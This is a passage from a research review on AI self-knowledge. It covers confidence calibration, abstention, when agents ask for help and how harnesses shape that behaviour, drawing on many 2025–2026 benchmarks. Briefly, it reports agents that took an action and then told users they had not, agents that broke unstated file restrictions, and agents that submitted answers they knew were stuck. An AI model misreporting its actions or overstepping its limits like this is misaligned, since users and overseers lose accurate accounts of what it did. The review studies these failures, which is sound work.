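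The profits are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. To make half the contracts solvable for every model, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that none had solved, replacing a few tasks for two models released later. A model could therefore earn the maximum by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general, even if it knew nothing about its own strengths.

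### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates. For each model and each running total of profit, they found the cut-off in stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions. On this account, the models chose badly because their estimates were too high, and better estimates would lead to better choices.

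There are two reasons to treat this result cautiously. The models wrote the estimate and then the decision on the same line, so the decision may have followed from the number just written. The test is also easy for a model that accepts nearly every contract. If it accepts 95% of them, a cut-off of zero predicts at least 95% of its decisions.

The researchers also worked out how much each model appeared to value money. At its cut-off *p*, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

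*p* × (value of gaining $1) = (1 − *p*) × (value of losing $1).

Every model valued more money above less, which the researchers took as a sign of rationality. But this equation gives that result for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so the check could hardly fail. The size of the cut-off is more informative. A model that accepts only when its estimated chance of success is above 80% acts as though losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. All the models appeared risk-averse in this sense, but the experiment cannot distinguish risk aversion from a model discounting its own inflated estimates.

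Stating an estimate first can change whether a model chooses to answer a question. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) let models abstain on hard questions, with or without first rating their chances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it got 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer right. That figure rose to 35.2% when it first considered its confidence, and to 39.4% when it first considered how much effort the question would take. The prompts led the model to use foresight that it had not used on its own. These prompts made little difference to Gemini 3.0 Flash, which rarely abstained in any condition.

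### Confidence during the work

The third experiment tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and it estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. An agent with emergent awareness should lower its estimate when an attempt is going wrong.

All the Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their estimates rose fastest on the tasks they would solve, which improved discrimination. Later, their estimates also rose on the tasks they would fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Four models, all from OpenAI, discriminated reliably better after submitting than after their first tool call. The four models that used hidden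 reasoning did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run or change it.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
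|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The estimates fell during the work, but the drop had little to do with how the work was going. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed. In all three models, the estimate made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than a standard review of the finished work did (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 against 0.51 to 0.58), though the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing model more confident.

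The two studies may disagree about the direction of the drift because they asked different models different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to look for signs of confusion.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An AUROC calculated across many tasks can be high even if the agent can't tell when an attempt is failing. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at easy tasks and 20% of its attempts at an equal number of hard ones. If it gives the same estimate of success for every attempt at an easy task, and the same lower estimate for every attempt at a hard one, its AUROC is 0.80.

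In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to forecast its own results on household tasks in a text-based game. From its first step, the agent could predict which tasks it was likely to fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the agent was much worse at predicting which attempts would fail.

The early steps of a run may contain few signs that it will fail. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) examined 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents and found that outside programs that read the first steps could barely do better than chance at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Signs of trouble accumulate later. Failed runs tend to be longer and to produce more errors, according to analyses that *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) cites. With complete records, one outside predictor reached an AUROC of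 0.94 on simulated telecom support tasks, but *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) questions how well such scores would hold up when comparing attempts at the same task.

Recognising the task may be enough for anticipatory awareness. The man with the stroke needs to know that he forgets things when he shops without a list, not which trip will go wrong. Emergent awareness requires more, because he has to notice during a trip that he is forgetting something. Some obstacles, such as a missing password, become apparent only during the work, so no forecast could include them.

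### When does the attempt begin?

Many current models reason at length before they write anything the user sees. A model asked whether it could solve a short programming task may write and check the program in its hidden reasoning, then present the result as a prediction. Something similar happened openly in a study by Khaitan and colleagues. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved two conjectures while it was still drawing up a list of them, and the researchers excluded both.

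In their first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues used models without hidden reasoning or switched it off, so that the models gave their estimates before any written working. But the models then lacked an ability they would normally use on hard tasks. In the contract prompt, the researchers accordingly asked about success in a single attempt without written reasoning. A model might know its limits much better or much worse with reasoning on.

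The third experiment allowed reasoning because the tasks were too long to complete without it. An agent cannot fix a fault in a large program without opening files, and the contents of those files affect what it does next. But the agent gave its first estimate after its first tool call, so this was not strictly a forecast made before starting. The observers in Kaddour and colleagues' study gave their estimates before any changes to the code, but after reading the code they could have drafted a repair in their reasoning first.

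Some tests do not ask for a forecast. The "knowledge boundary" test in *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model whether it knows how to solve a problem only after it has answered. A good score is evidence that the model can review its work, but not that it can foresee failure.

A prediction that involves reasoning can still count as foresight. The useful measure is how much of the work of an attempt the model has already done when it decides. The man with the stroke might foresee trouble by walking through the shop in his mind and losing track at the fourth item. That counts because he is still at home and the rehearsal takes far less effort than the trip. By the same standard, a model that thinks for a minute and then hands over a six-hour task has anticipated a problem, whereas a model that struggles with a mathematics question for ten minutes and then reports a 20% chance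 of success has only noticed one, even if the 20% is the first thing the user sees.

Researchers can also look for signs of failure in a model's activations before it starts reasoning. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of four open reasoning models at the last token of a mathematics question. The classifiers predicted whether the model would solve the question with 97 to 99% accuracy, compared with 56 to 72% for classifiers that saw only features such as the question's length and notation. These features are crude, so the activations may still have reflected how hard the question was for any model. The activation classifiers were also less accurate, at 70 to 89%, when trained and tested only on primary-school problems.

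The models did not use this information to abstain. They attempted every mathematics question that they went on to get wrong, even when told to admit that a problem was beyond them. On programming tasks, the activations before reasoning predicted the outcome less accurately, at 77 to 94%. Once the models had written 2% of their reasoning, the balance of confident and uncertain phrases predicted the outcome with 97 to 100% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording of a programming task reveals less about its difficulty, so a model has to begin work before the signs of failure become clear.

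## Asking for help: a gap in the task or a limit of the system?

Suppose the wife of the man with the stroke asks him to buy cheese without saying which kind, and he phones her from the shop to find out. Any shopper might do that, because only she knows the answer. The call suggests that he is managing his deficit only if he phones because he has forgotten what she asked for.

AI systems ask for help both when a task is missing information and when they reach the limits of their own ability. A user might ask for statistics on "quick pit stops" from a motor-racing database that never defines "quick", which leaves a gap in the task. A small, cheap model might ask a larger one for advice on repairing a program because of its own capability limit: it often gets such repairs wrong. A more capable system would still have to ask what "quick" means, but it might repair the program unaided.

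Most tests of asking for help measure whether a system asks when the task is missing information. Such gaps are easier to create than limits of the system, because a researcher can delete a fact from a task and know that every model lacks it. But an agent can notice a gap such as a missing definition by reading the request and the data carefully, without estimating its own ability. Success on these tests is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks.

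### What models blame for their difficulty

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested whether models could tell a gap in the task from a limit of their own. They assembled 650 cases that a model might fail for one of three reasons: the question was ambiguous (250 cases), the supplied documents lacked a necessary fact (250), or the documents contained the answer but the question was too hard (150). The model had to choose between asking the user, searching for more documents and reasoning step by step.

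GPT-4o chose to ask the user in 76% of the ambiguous cases but recognised only 20% of the questions that were too hard. The figures for Llama-3-70B were 97% and 2%. Neither model was good at spotting ambiguity. When they labelled a case ambiguous, GPT-4o was right 41% of the time and Llama-3-70B 39%. About 38% of all cases were ambiguous, so labelling every case that way would have been nearly as accurate. In one example, the user wants a yoga class in New York, the only document is about classes in London, and the model asks whether the user means London.

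All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern still shows that a request for help can hide a capability limit. A model that asks the user to clarify a clear question may look careful when it has failed to understand it.

### HiL-Bench

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a much harder test of task gaps. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database questions. The resulting 1,131 "blockers" include missing values, ambiguous phrases and contradictory requirements. The agent cannot guess the answers or find them by searching, but it has a tool called ask_human. Behind the tool, another language model compares each question with the list of blockers. It returns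 the missing information if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

The researchers kept a task only if models almost never solved it without the tool and at least one model usually solved it when given all the information. This rules out, as far as possible, failures caused by the models' limited capability.

They score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

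precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, so asking about everything results in a low score.

The next table gives the results for four models. Success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts.

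| Tasks and model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
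| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of which didn't address a blocker. The researchers later tested GPT-5.5, which reached an Ask-F1 of 53% and solved 29% of all tasks.

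The drop in success exaggerates how badly the models ask. An agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, so it can ask about most of what it needs to know and still fail most tasks. If Claude resolved each blocker in a four-blocker database task with an independent probability of 61.2%, it would resolve all four in 0.612⁴ ≈ 14% of attempts, and would succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to its actual success rate of 39.3%.

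### When do the questions come?

In a further experiment on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description and the ask_human tool but could not look at the database or its documentation. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself.

This suggests that most of Claude's questions depend on noticing a problem during the work, which makes them the counterpart of recognition compensation. It doesn't show that Claude lacks foresight, because some gaps can't be seen from the description, as when a database turns out to have seven similar columns of ratings. Even when the description contains a vague word such as "quick", an agent may reasonably expect the documentation to define it. Trinh and colleagues designed the blockers to emerge as the agent explores, so their benchmark gives it little opportunity to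 ask in advance.

Exploring also differs from attempting the task. An agent that reads the documentation, finds no definition and asks before writing a query has checked for the missing information without yet attempting the task. Recall doesn't distinguish this agent from one that asks after three failed queries.

Trinh and colleagues also report that Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The 45% rate they cite for one class of failures on database tasks represents nine cases out of 20, from runs in which Claude had no way to ask. With ask_human available, the count was eight out of 20. Claude may well detect uncertainty without acting on it, but this is a small sample from which to conclude that it generally does so.

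### Training a model to ask

The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, by reinforcement learning. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it received a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about. The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested both on 30 new tasks from each domain.

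Precision, recall and the rate of solved tasks all improved. The version trained on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than learning rules specific to databases or software.

The transfer is evidence that the model learned more than narrow rules about databases. But both sets of tasks came from the same benchmark, included the ask_human tool and always contained several blockers, so the model could also have learned to expect gaps whenever that tool is available. The reward encourages looking for them. In a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or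 about 15%. The improved precision shows that the model learned more than to ask often, but it was never given a task with nothing missing, where every question would have been unnecessary.

One check would be to leave ask_human available on tasks that have no missing information. If the model had learned only that these tasks have gaps, it would still ask. If it asked mainly on the complete tasks that it went on to fail, its questions would be evidence about its capability limits, which the present results cannot provide.

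### Recognising a blocker and carrying on

Some tasks have a gap that asking questions can't fill. An agent can't recover eleven records if only five ever existed, and should report this and stop. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, built 96 such blocked tasks for a computer terminal and another 96 for a simulated retail service, and kept the feasible originals for comparison. Despite the title, their definition of feasible depends on the task and its surroundings, not on which agent attempts it. The blocked tasks therefore test whether an agent abstains when the task has a gap.

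An agent based on GPT-5.5 gets credit for a blocked task only if it identifies the blocker, doesn't invent a result, formally abandons the task itself and gives the right reason. Before any attempt to improve it, the agent identified the blocker in 54 of 64 terminal tasks but met all four conditions in only 26.

This resembles the gap between information about tool need in a model's activations and the model's tool calls, but here the agent's own written record shows that it recognized the problem. That is better evidence of recognition, because nobody had to train a probe to find it. The scoring may overstate the gap, however. To abandon a terminal task, the agent had to write a file with a prescribed name, so the 28 cases may include some in which it gave up sensibly but not in the required way.

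*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures across 17 models. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out the first version in each pair, but a single change in the second means it should refuse or ask. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the first versions and 59.1% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Within a model, success on one version of a pair hardly predicted success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10.

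The models did best when the agent lacked a necessary tool, getting both versions right in 67% of pairs on average, and worst when sources of evidence conflicted, at 28%. A missing tool is a limit of the system, so it is closer to a capability limit than an undefined word is. But the agent can discover a missing tool by reading the list of tools, which would not reveal a weakness such as being bad at long division.

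In some tasks, the warning appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned the warning when the agent went ahead, though the model may have overlooked it in a long result. Other failures came from acting too early. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs, or 2.6%, the agent took the action and then told the user, or implied, that it had not.

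AgentAbstain's results also show no sign that the models were more careful when the stakes were higher. They refused or asked in 63.0% of the cases where they should have held off on making a change, such as a deletion or payment, and in 62.0% of those where they should have held off only on giving a report. The two groups contain different tasks, so this isn't a controlled test.

### Who does the abstaining?

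A harness can make an agent look more aware of its limits than it is. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of the terminal agent whose harness inspected the environment and could write the file that abandons a task. Counting every valid file as the agent's work would have credited it with 53 of 64 blocked tasks. The harness had written all 53 files, so the agent's own score was zero. This is a clear case of external compensation, in which something outside the agent makes up for its limits.

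The researchers then ran two searches for better harnesses without changing the model. In each of eight rounds, GPT-5.5 proposed three sets of changes to the instructions and control code, and the search kept the best version so far. One search rewarded only correct abstention on blocked tasks, while the other also rewarded solving feasible tasks.

| Tasks and what the search rewarded | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Feasible tasks solved |
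|---|---|---|
| Terminal, abstention only | 45.3% → 93.8% | not part of the search |
| Terminal, both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail, abstention only | 42.2% → 60.9% | not part of the search |
| Retail, both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

These scores come from the tasks used to choose the harnesses. On 32 new blocked retail tasks, the harness chosen for abstention handled eight correctly, the same as before the search. It also solved only nine of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. None of those failures was a mistaken abstention, so the new harness must have disrupted the work in some other way. The harness chosen for both aims handled ten blocked tasks and solved 19 feasible ones, but with one run per task, handling two more blocked tasks is no evidence of improvement. No version handled any of the 11 new tasks whose blocker appeared only during the work. Chen and colleagues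 did not measure whether the much larger gains on terminal tasks carried over to new blocked tasks.

Even when the agent itself writes that it is abandoning the task, the harness may have prompted it to do so. In its first round, the terminal search for both aims adopted a component called ExitFeasibilityCheck, whose name suggests that it makes the agent consider feasibility before finishing. On Bivona and colleagues' scale, this would count as cued rather than spontaneous recognition.

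Ordinary harnesses also affect how often agents ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on tasks with ambiguous or missing information. Averaged over the models, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, mostly because of NullClaw. The rate at which a model is reported to ask for clarification therefore depends partly on the software around it.

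How often the agents asked for help also depended on what the request left out. When the goal was missing, they often stopped to ask. When a restriction was missing, such as which files the agent may read, they asked in only about 4% of runs, a figure inferred from Huang and colleagues' estimates of how much clarification would improve results. They completed 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke the unstated restriction in every task they completed. This is a serious problem for users but weak evidence about awareness, because the request may have given no hint that a restriction existed.

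### How often deployed agents ask

Developers have published little about how AI systems ask for help in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

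Anthropic suggests that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. A simpler explanation is that a complex programming task leaves more decisions open, so even an agent certain to succeed would have more to ask about.

The reasons for stopping favour this explanation. A sample of 500,000 turns, which Claude itself sorted into categories, gave these as the most common:

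| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Almost all of these concern the user's preferences, permission or information, which a more capable agent might also need. None is a warning to the user that the task is probably too hard for Claude. Such warnings could be among the remaining 8%, or Claude could be presenting some of its own difficulties as questions about the task, as GPT-4o did in the test of ambiguous questions. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, so some of these questions may be a trained response to vague requests.

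### Asking because the system is too weak

Ackerman's Delegate Game comes closer to testing requests that concern a capability limit, because nothing was missing from its questions. Agents that work with a stronger adviser face a similar choice repeatedly during a task. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, took the decision away from the agent, on the grounds that models are poor at locating their own errors. They paired Gemini 3 Flash, which did the work, with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added a small program that decides when to consult it. The program considers only how far the work has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the adviser has already helped. These give 24 possible situations. In training, the program tries consulting and not consulting in each, and learns which gives the higher average of

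task success − (price per consultation × number of consultations),

where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The price plays the same part as the cost of help, *k*, in the scoring rule.

On 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18% alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62%, and the pair solved 48% at about half the stronger model's cost. On two other benchmarks, consulting the stronger model closed 44% and 81% of the gap between the two. So a system can get well-timed help with a capability limit even if the model doing the work does not detect that it is the weaker one, because a separate program watches for errors.

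Sowietzki and colleagues also let the coordinating model decide when to consult. The program balanced success and cost better on all three benchmarks. But it had learned from the results of earlier tasks of the same kind, while the coordinating model had only its instructions, so the difference may be due as much to experience as to self-knowledge.

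## Do stated limitations agree with what models do?

The man with the stroke might tell his therapist that he forgets things and then leave for the shop without a list. A language model can likewise write that it is unreliable at long multiplication and then multiply two twelve-digit numbers unaided. Either one may or may not state a limit, and may or may not act on it, which gives four possible combinations.

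| | Model asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers | Person with a brain injury |
|---|---|---|
| States the limit and acts on it | Writes that it is unreliable at this and calls the calculator | Says that he forgets things and writes a list |
| States it but does not act | Writes that it is unreliable, then multiplies unaided | Says that he forgets things and leaves without a list |
| Acts on it but does not state it | Writes that it can do such sums, but calls the calculator | Denies that an arm is paralysed, but avoids tasks that need it |
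| Does neither | Writes that it can do such sums and gets the product wrong | Denies that a leg is paralysed and tries to walk |

Patients who deny their paralysis have anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own disorder. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes people paralysed on one side who say they can walk or climb stairs, and who often deny the paralysis even after trying and failing. Yet some patients who deny their paralysis avoid tasks that require the paralysed limb, according to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*.

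Some patients can list their difficulties in an interview but fail to anticipate them an hour later. They are the closest match for models that state a limit without acting on it. Other patients admit a deficit but play it down, and *Visuospatial Neglect* notes that this may continue after their awareness has improved. A patient in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* mentioned her weak arm only after insistent questioning, and added that she wasn't left-handed anyway. She also said that she helped the arm a little, so she compensated to some extent.

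Words and actions agree in both the first and last rows of the table, so agreement alone is not evidence of self-knowledge. A model that expresses doubt and answers anyway is not always making a mistake, because how confident it should be before answering depends on the penalty for an error. A researcher therefore has to know the penalty to judge whether a model's words and actions agree.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

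Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, called RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They stated the scoring rule in the prompt to ten models and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 points. They asked each model for its answer and confidence in the same reply. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and two easier sets in science and primary-school mathematics.

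The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, they answered almost everything even when the scoring rule made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. Also telling them to use their confidence and abstain when it was too low made almost no difference.

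The researchers then applied the scoring rule using the models' stated confidence, counting an answer only if that confidence reached the threshold for the penalty. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by one plus the penalty, so a model that got everything wrong would score between −0.91 and −0.99, and one that always abstained would score 0.

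| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own choices | Score from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 93.5% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the ten models' scores by 0.313 to 0.685. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but do not act on it. However, all ten scores remained below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. Much of the gain must have come from answering fewer questions, and the gain does not show that the models' confidence was a reliable guide to which questions to answer.

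The models also failed for different reasons. GPT-5-nano stated a limit but did not act on it. It gave itself a 51% chance of being right on average, and it kept answering with a penalty of 10, where answering at that confidence has an expected score of 0.51 − 10 × 0.49 ≈ −4.4 points. GPT-4.1-mini neither stated its limit nor acted on it. It stated 91% confidence, but its calibration error implies that it was right only about 7% of the time. A penalty of 10 requires confidence of 10/11, or 91%, so its answers were roughly consistent with its stated confidence at that penalty and clearly contradicted it only at higher ones.

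The prompt may have contributed to the flat abstention. Both versions told the model to "provide your best answer", which encourages answering. Both also asked for the confidence after the answer, so the model may already have committed itself by the time it wrote the number. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models wrote their estimates before deciding, and nearly all their decisions were consistent with those inflated estimates.

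### Open models and stated thresholds

A model that ignores a penalty may have failed to work out the threshold the penalty implies. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, removed that step by stating the threshold *t* in the prompt and telling the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below *t*. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above *t*.

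To comply, a model must have the option to abstain, compare the threshold with its chance of being right, and have a usable estimate of that chance. A scoring rule supplies at most the first two. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a similar rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its probability of success.

Moon tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. For 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

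| Model | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5, with the line | Threshold 0.9, with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 5 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 8 | 92 | 94 |
| Average of all twelve versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention or left it unchanged, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. A sentence that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold still produced 55% abstention. These models were responding to an external cue, the invitation to abstain, rather than to the threshold's value.

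Abstaining on more than 90% of questions at each of these thresholds can be rational if a model puts its chance of being right below 50% on nearly every question. OLMo 3 would have had to rate its chances that low on 483 of the 500 questions, and when it had to answer those, it was right only 32% of the time. But without the added line, the models made inconsistent decisions about individual questions. A model that declines a question when it needs a 50% chance of being right should not answer the same question when it needs 90%. On average, the decisions were inconsistent for 13.5% of questions, rising to 40.1% for one version of OLMo 3.

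Moon also ran a test in which the model didn't have to estimate anything. The prompt included one of the model's earlier answers and the probability that it was correct, and the model had to either give that answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the twelve versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. Poor self-knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation, because these models rarely applied the rule even when they had the probability.

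The ability to apply the rule is not enough either. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test. But when they had to judge their own chances, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

These findings conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that GPT-4o and other models abstain more as an instructed threshold rises. Model size may be one reason, but two models with 32 billion parameters moved by only about a point in Moon's study, and RiskEval included much larger ones. The instructions also differed. Kumaran and colleagues told their models to rate their confidence before comparing it with the threshold, and models may need that kind of guidance to follow a threshold.

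Both studies found that models can respond to a threshold in the right direction and still be far from complying with it. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Moon also cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading commercial models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

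### What stated confidence measures

Comparing a model's words with its actions is informative only if we know what the words reflect. A model might work out its confidence when asked, or it might have already assessed its answer and simply retrieve the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these alternatives, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

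The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer. A language model processes text in order, so the request cannot affect its activations at the earlier line break. Yet steering those activations raised or lowered the rating. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a question on which the model had low confidence, a high rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Steering at the last position before the answer had no such effect.

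The researchers also blocked information from passing between positions. When the position that produced the rating could not draw directly on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When it could not draw on the line break, about 21% changed if the prompt was short. The model apparently assesses its answer just after producing it and retrieves that assessment later, although the modest effect suggests that information also travels by other routes.

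The probabilities behind the answer explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations after the answer explained 38.0%, so the assessment is more than a simple report of those probabilities. This fits the earlier finding that stated and internal confidence each help to predict abstention. It also means that a rating given after an answer is a review of that answer rather than a forecast.

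Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how closely models' stated confidence tracks the correctness of their answers and their willingness to commit to them. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing that another decision would follow. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to replace it with "I don't know".

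Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For confidence calculated from token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness because the model uses it to decide. If a model withholds every answer that it rates below 70%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without written reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran takes this as evidence that stated confidence includes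 a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from any estimate of being right.

Another explanation is that the models misjudge their chances of being right and then act on those estimates. Excess confidence in its chemistry answers, for example, would make a model commit to them without making them more likely to be right. That excess would remain after Kumaran's subtraction and look like a readiness to commit, even though it was an error in estimating correctness. On either explanation, the rating is a better guide to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is true.

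Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. Using activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, they predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Using activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered, they scored 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared only after the model had an answer to evaluate, which is closer to emergent than to anticipatory awareness. The near-chance prediction of correctness before the answer contrasts with earlier studies, where probes succeeded on mathematics and programming tasks.

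Steering provided some evidence that the internal signal behind stated confidence affects abstention. Kumaran took the direction in Gemma 4's activations that separated high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

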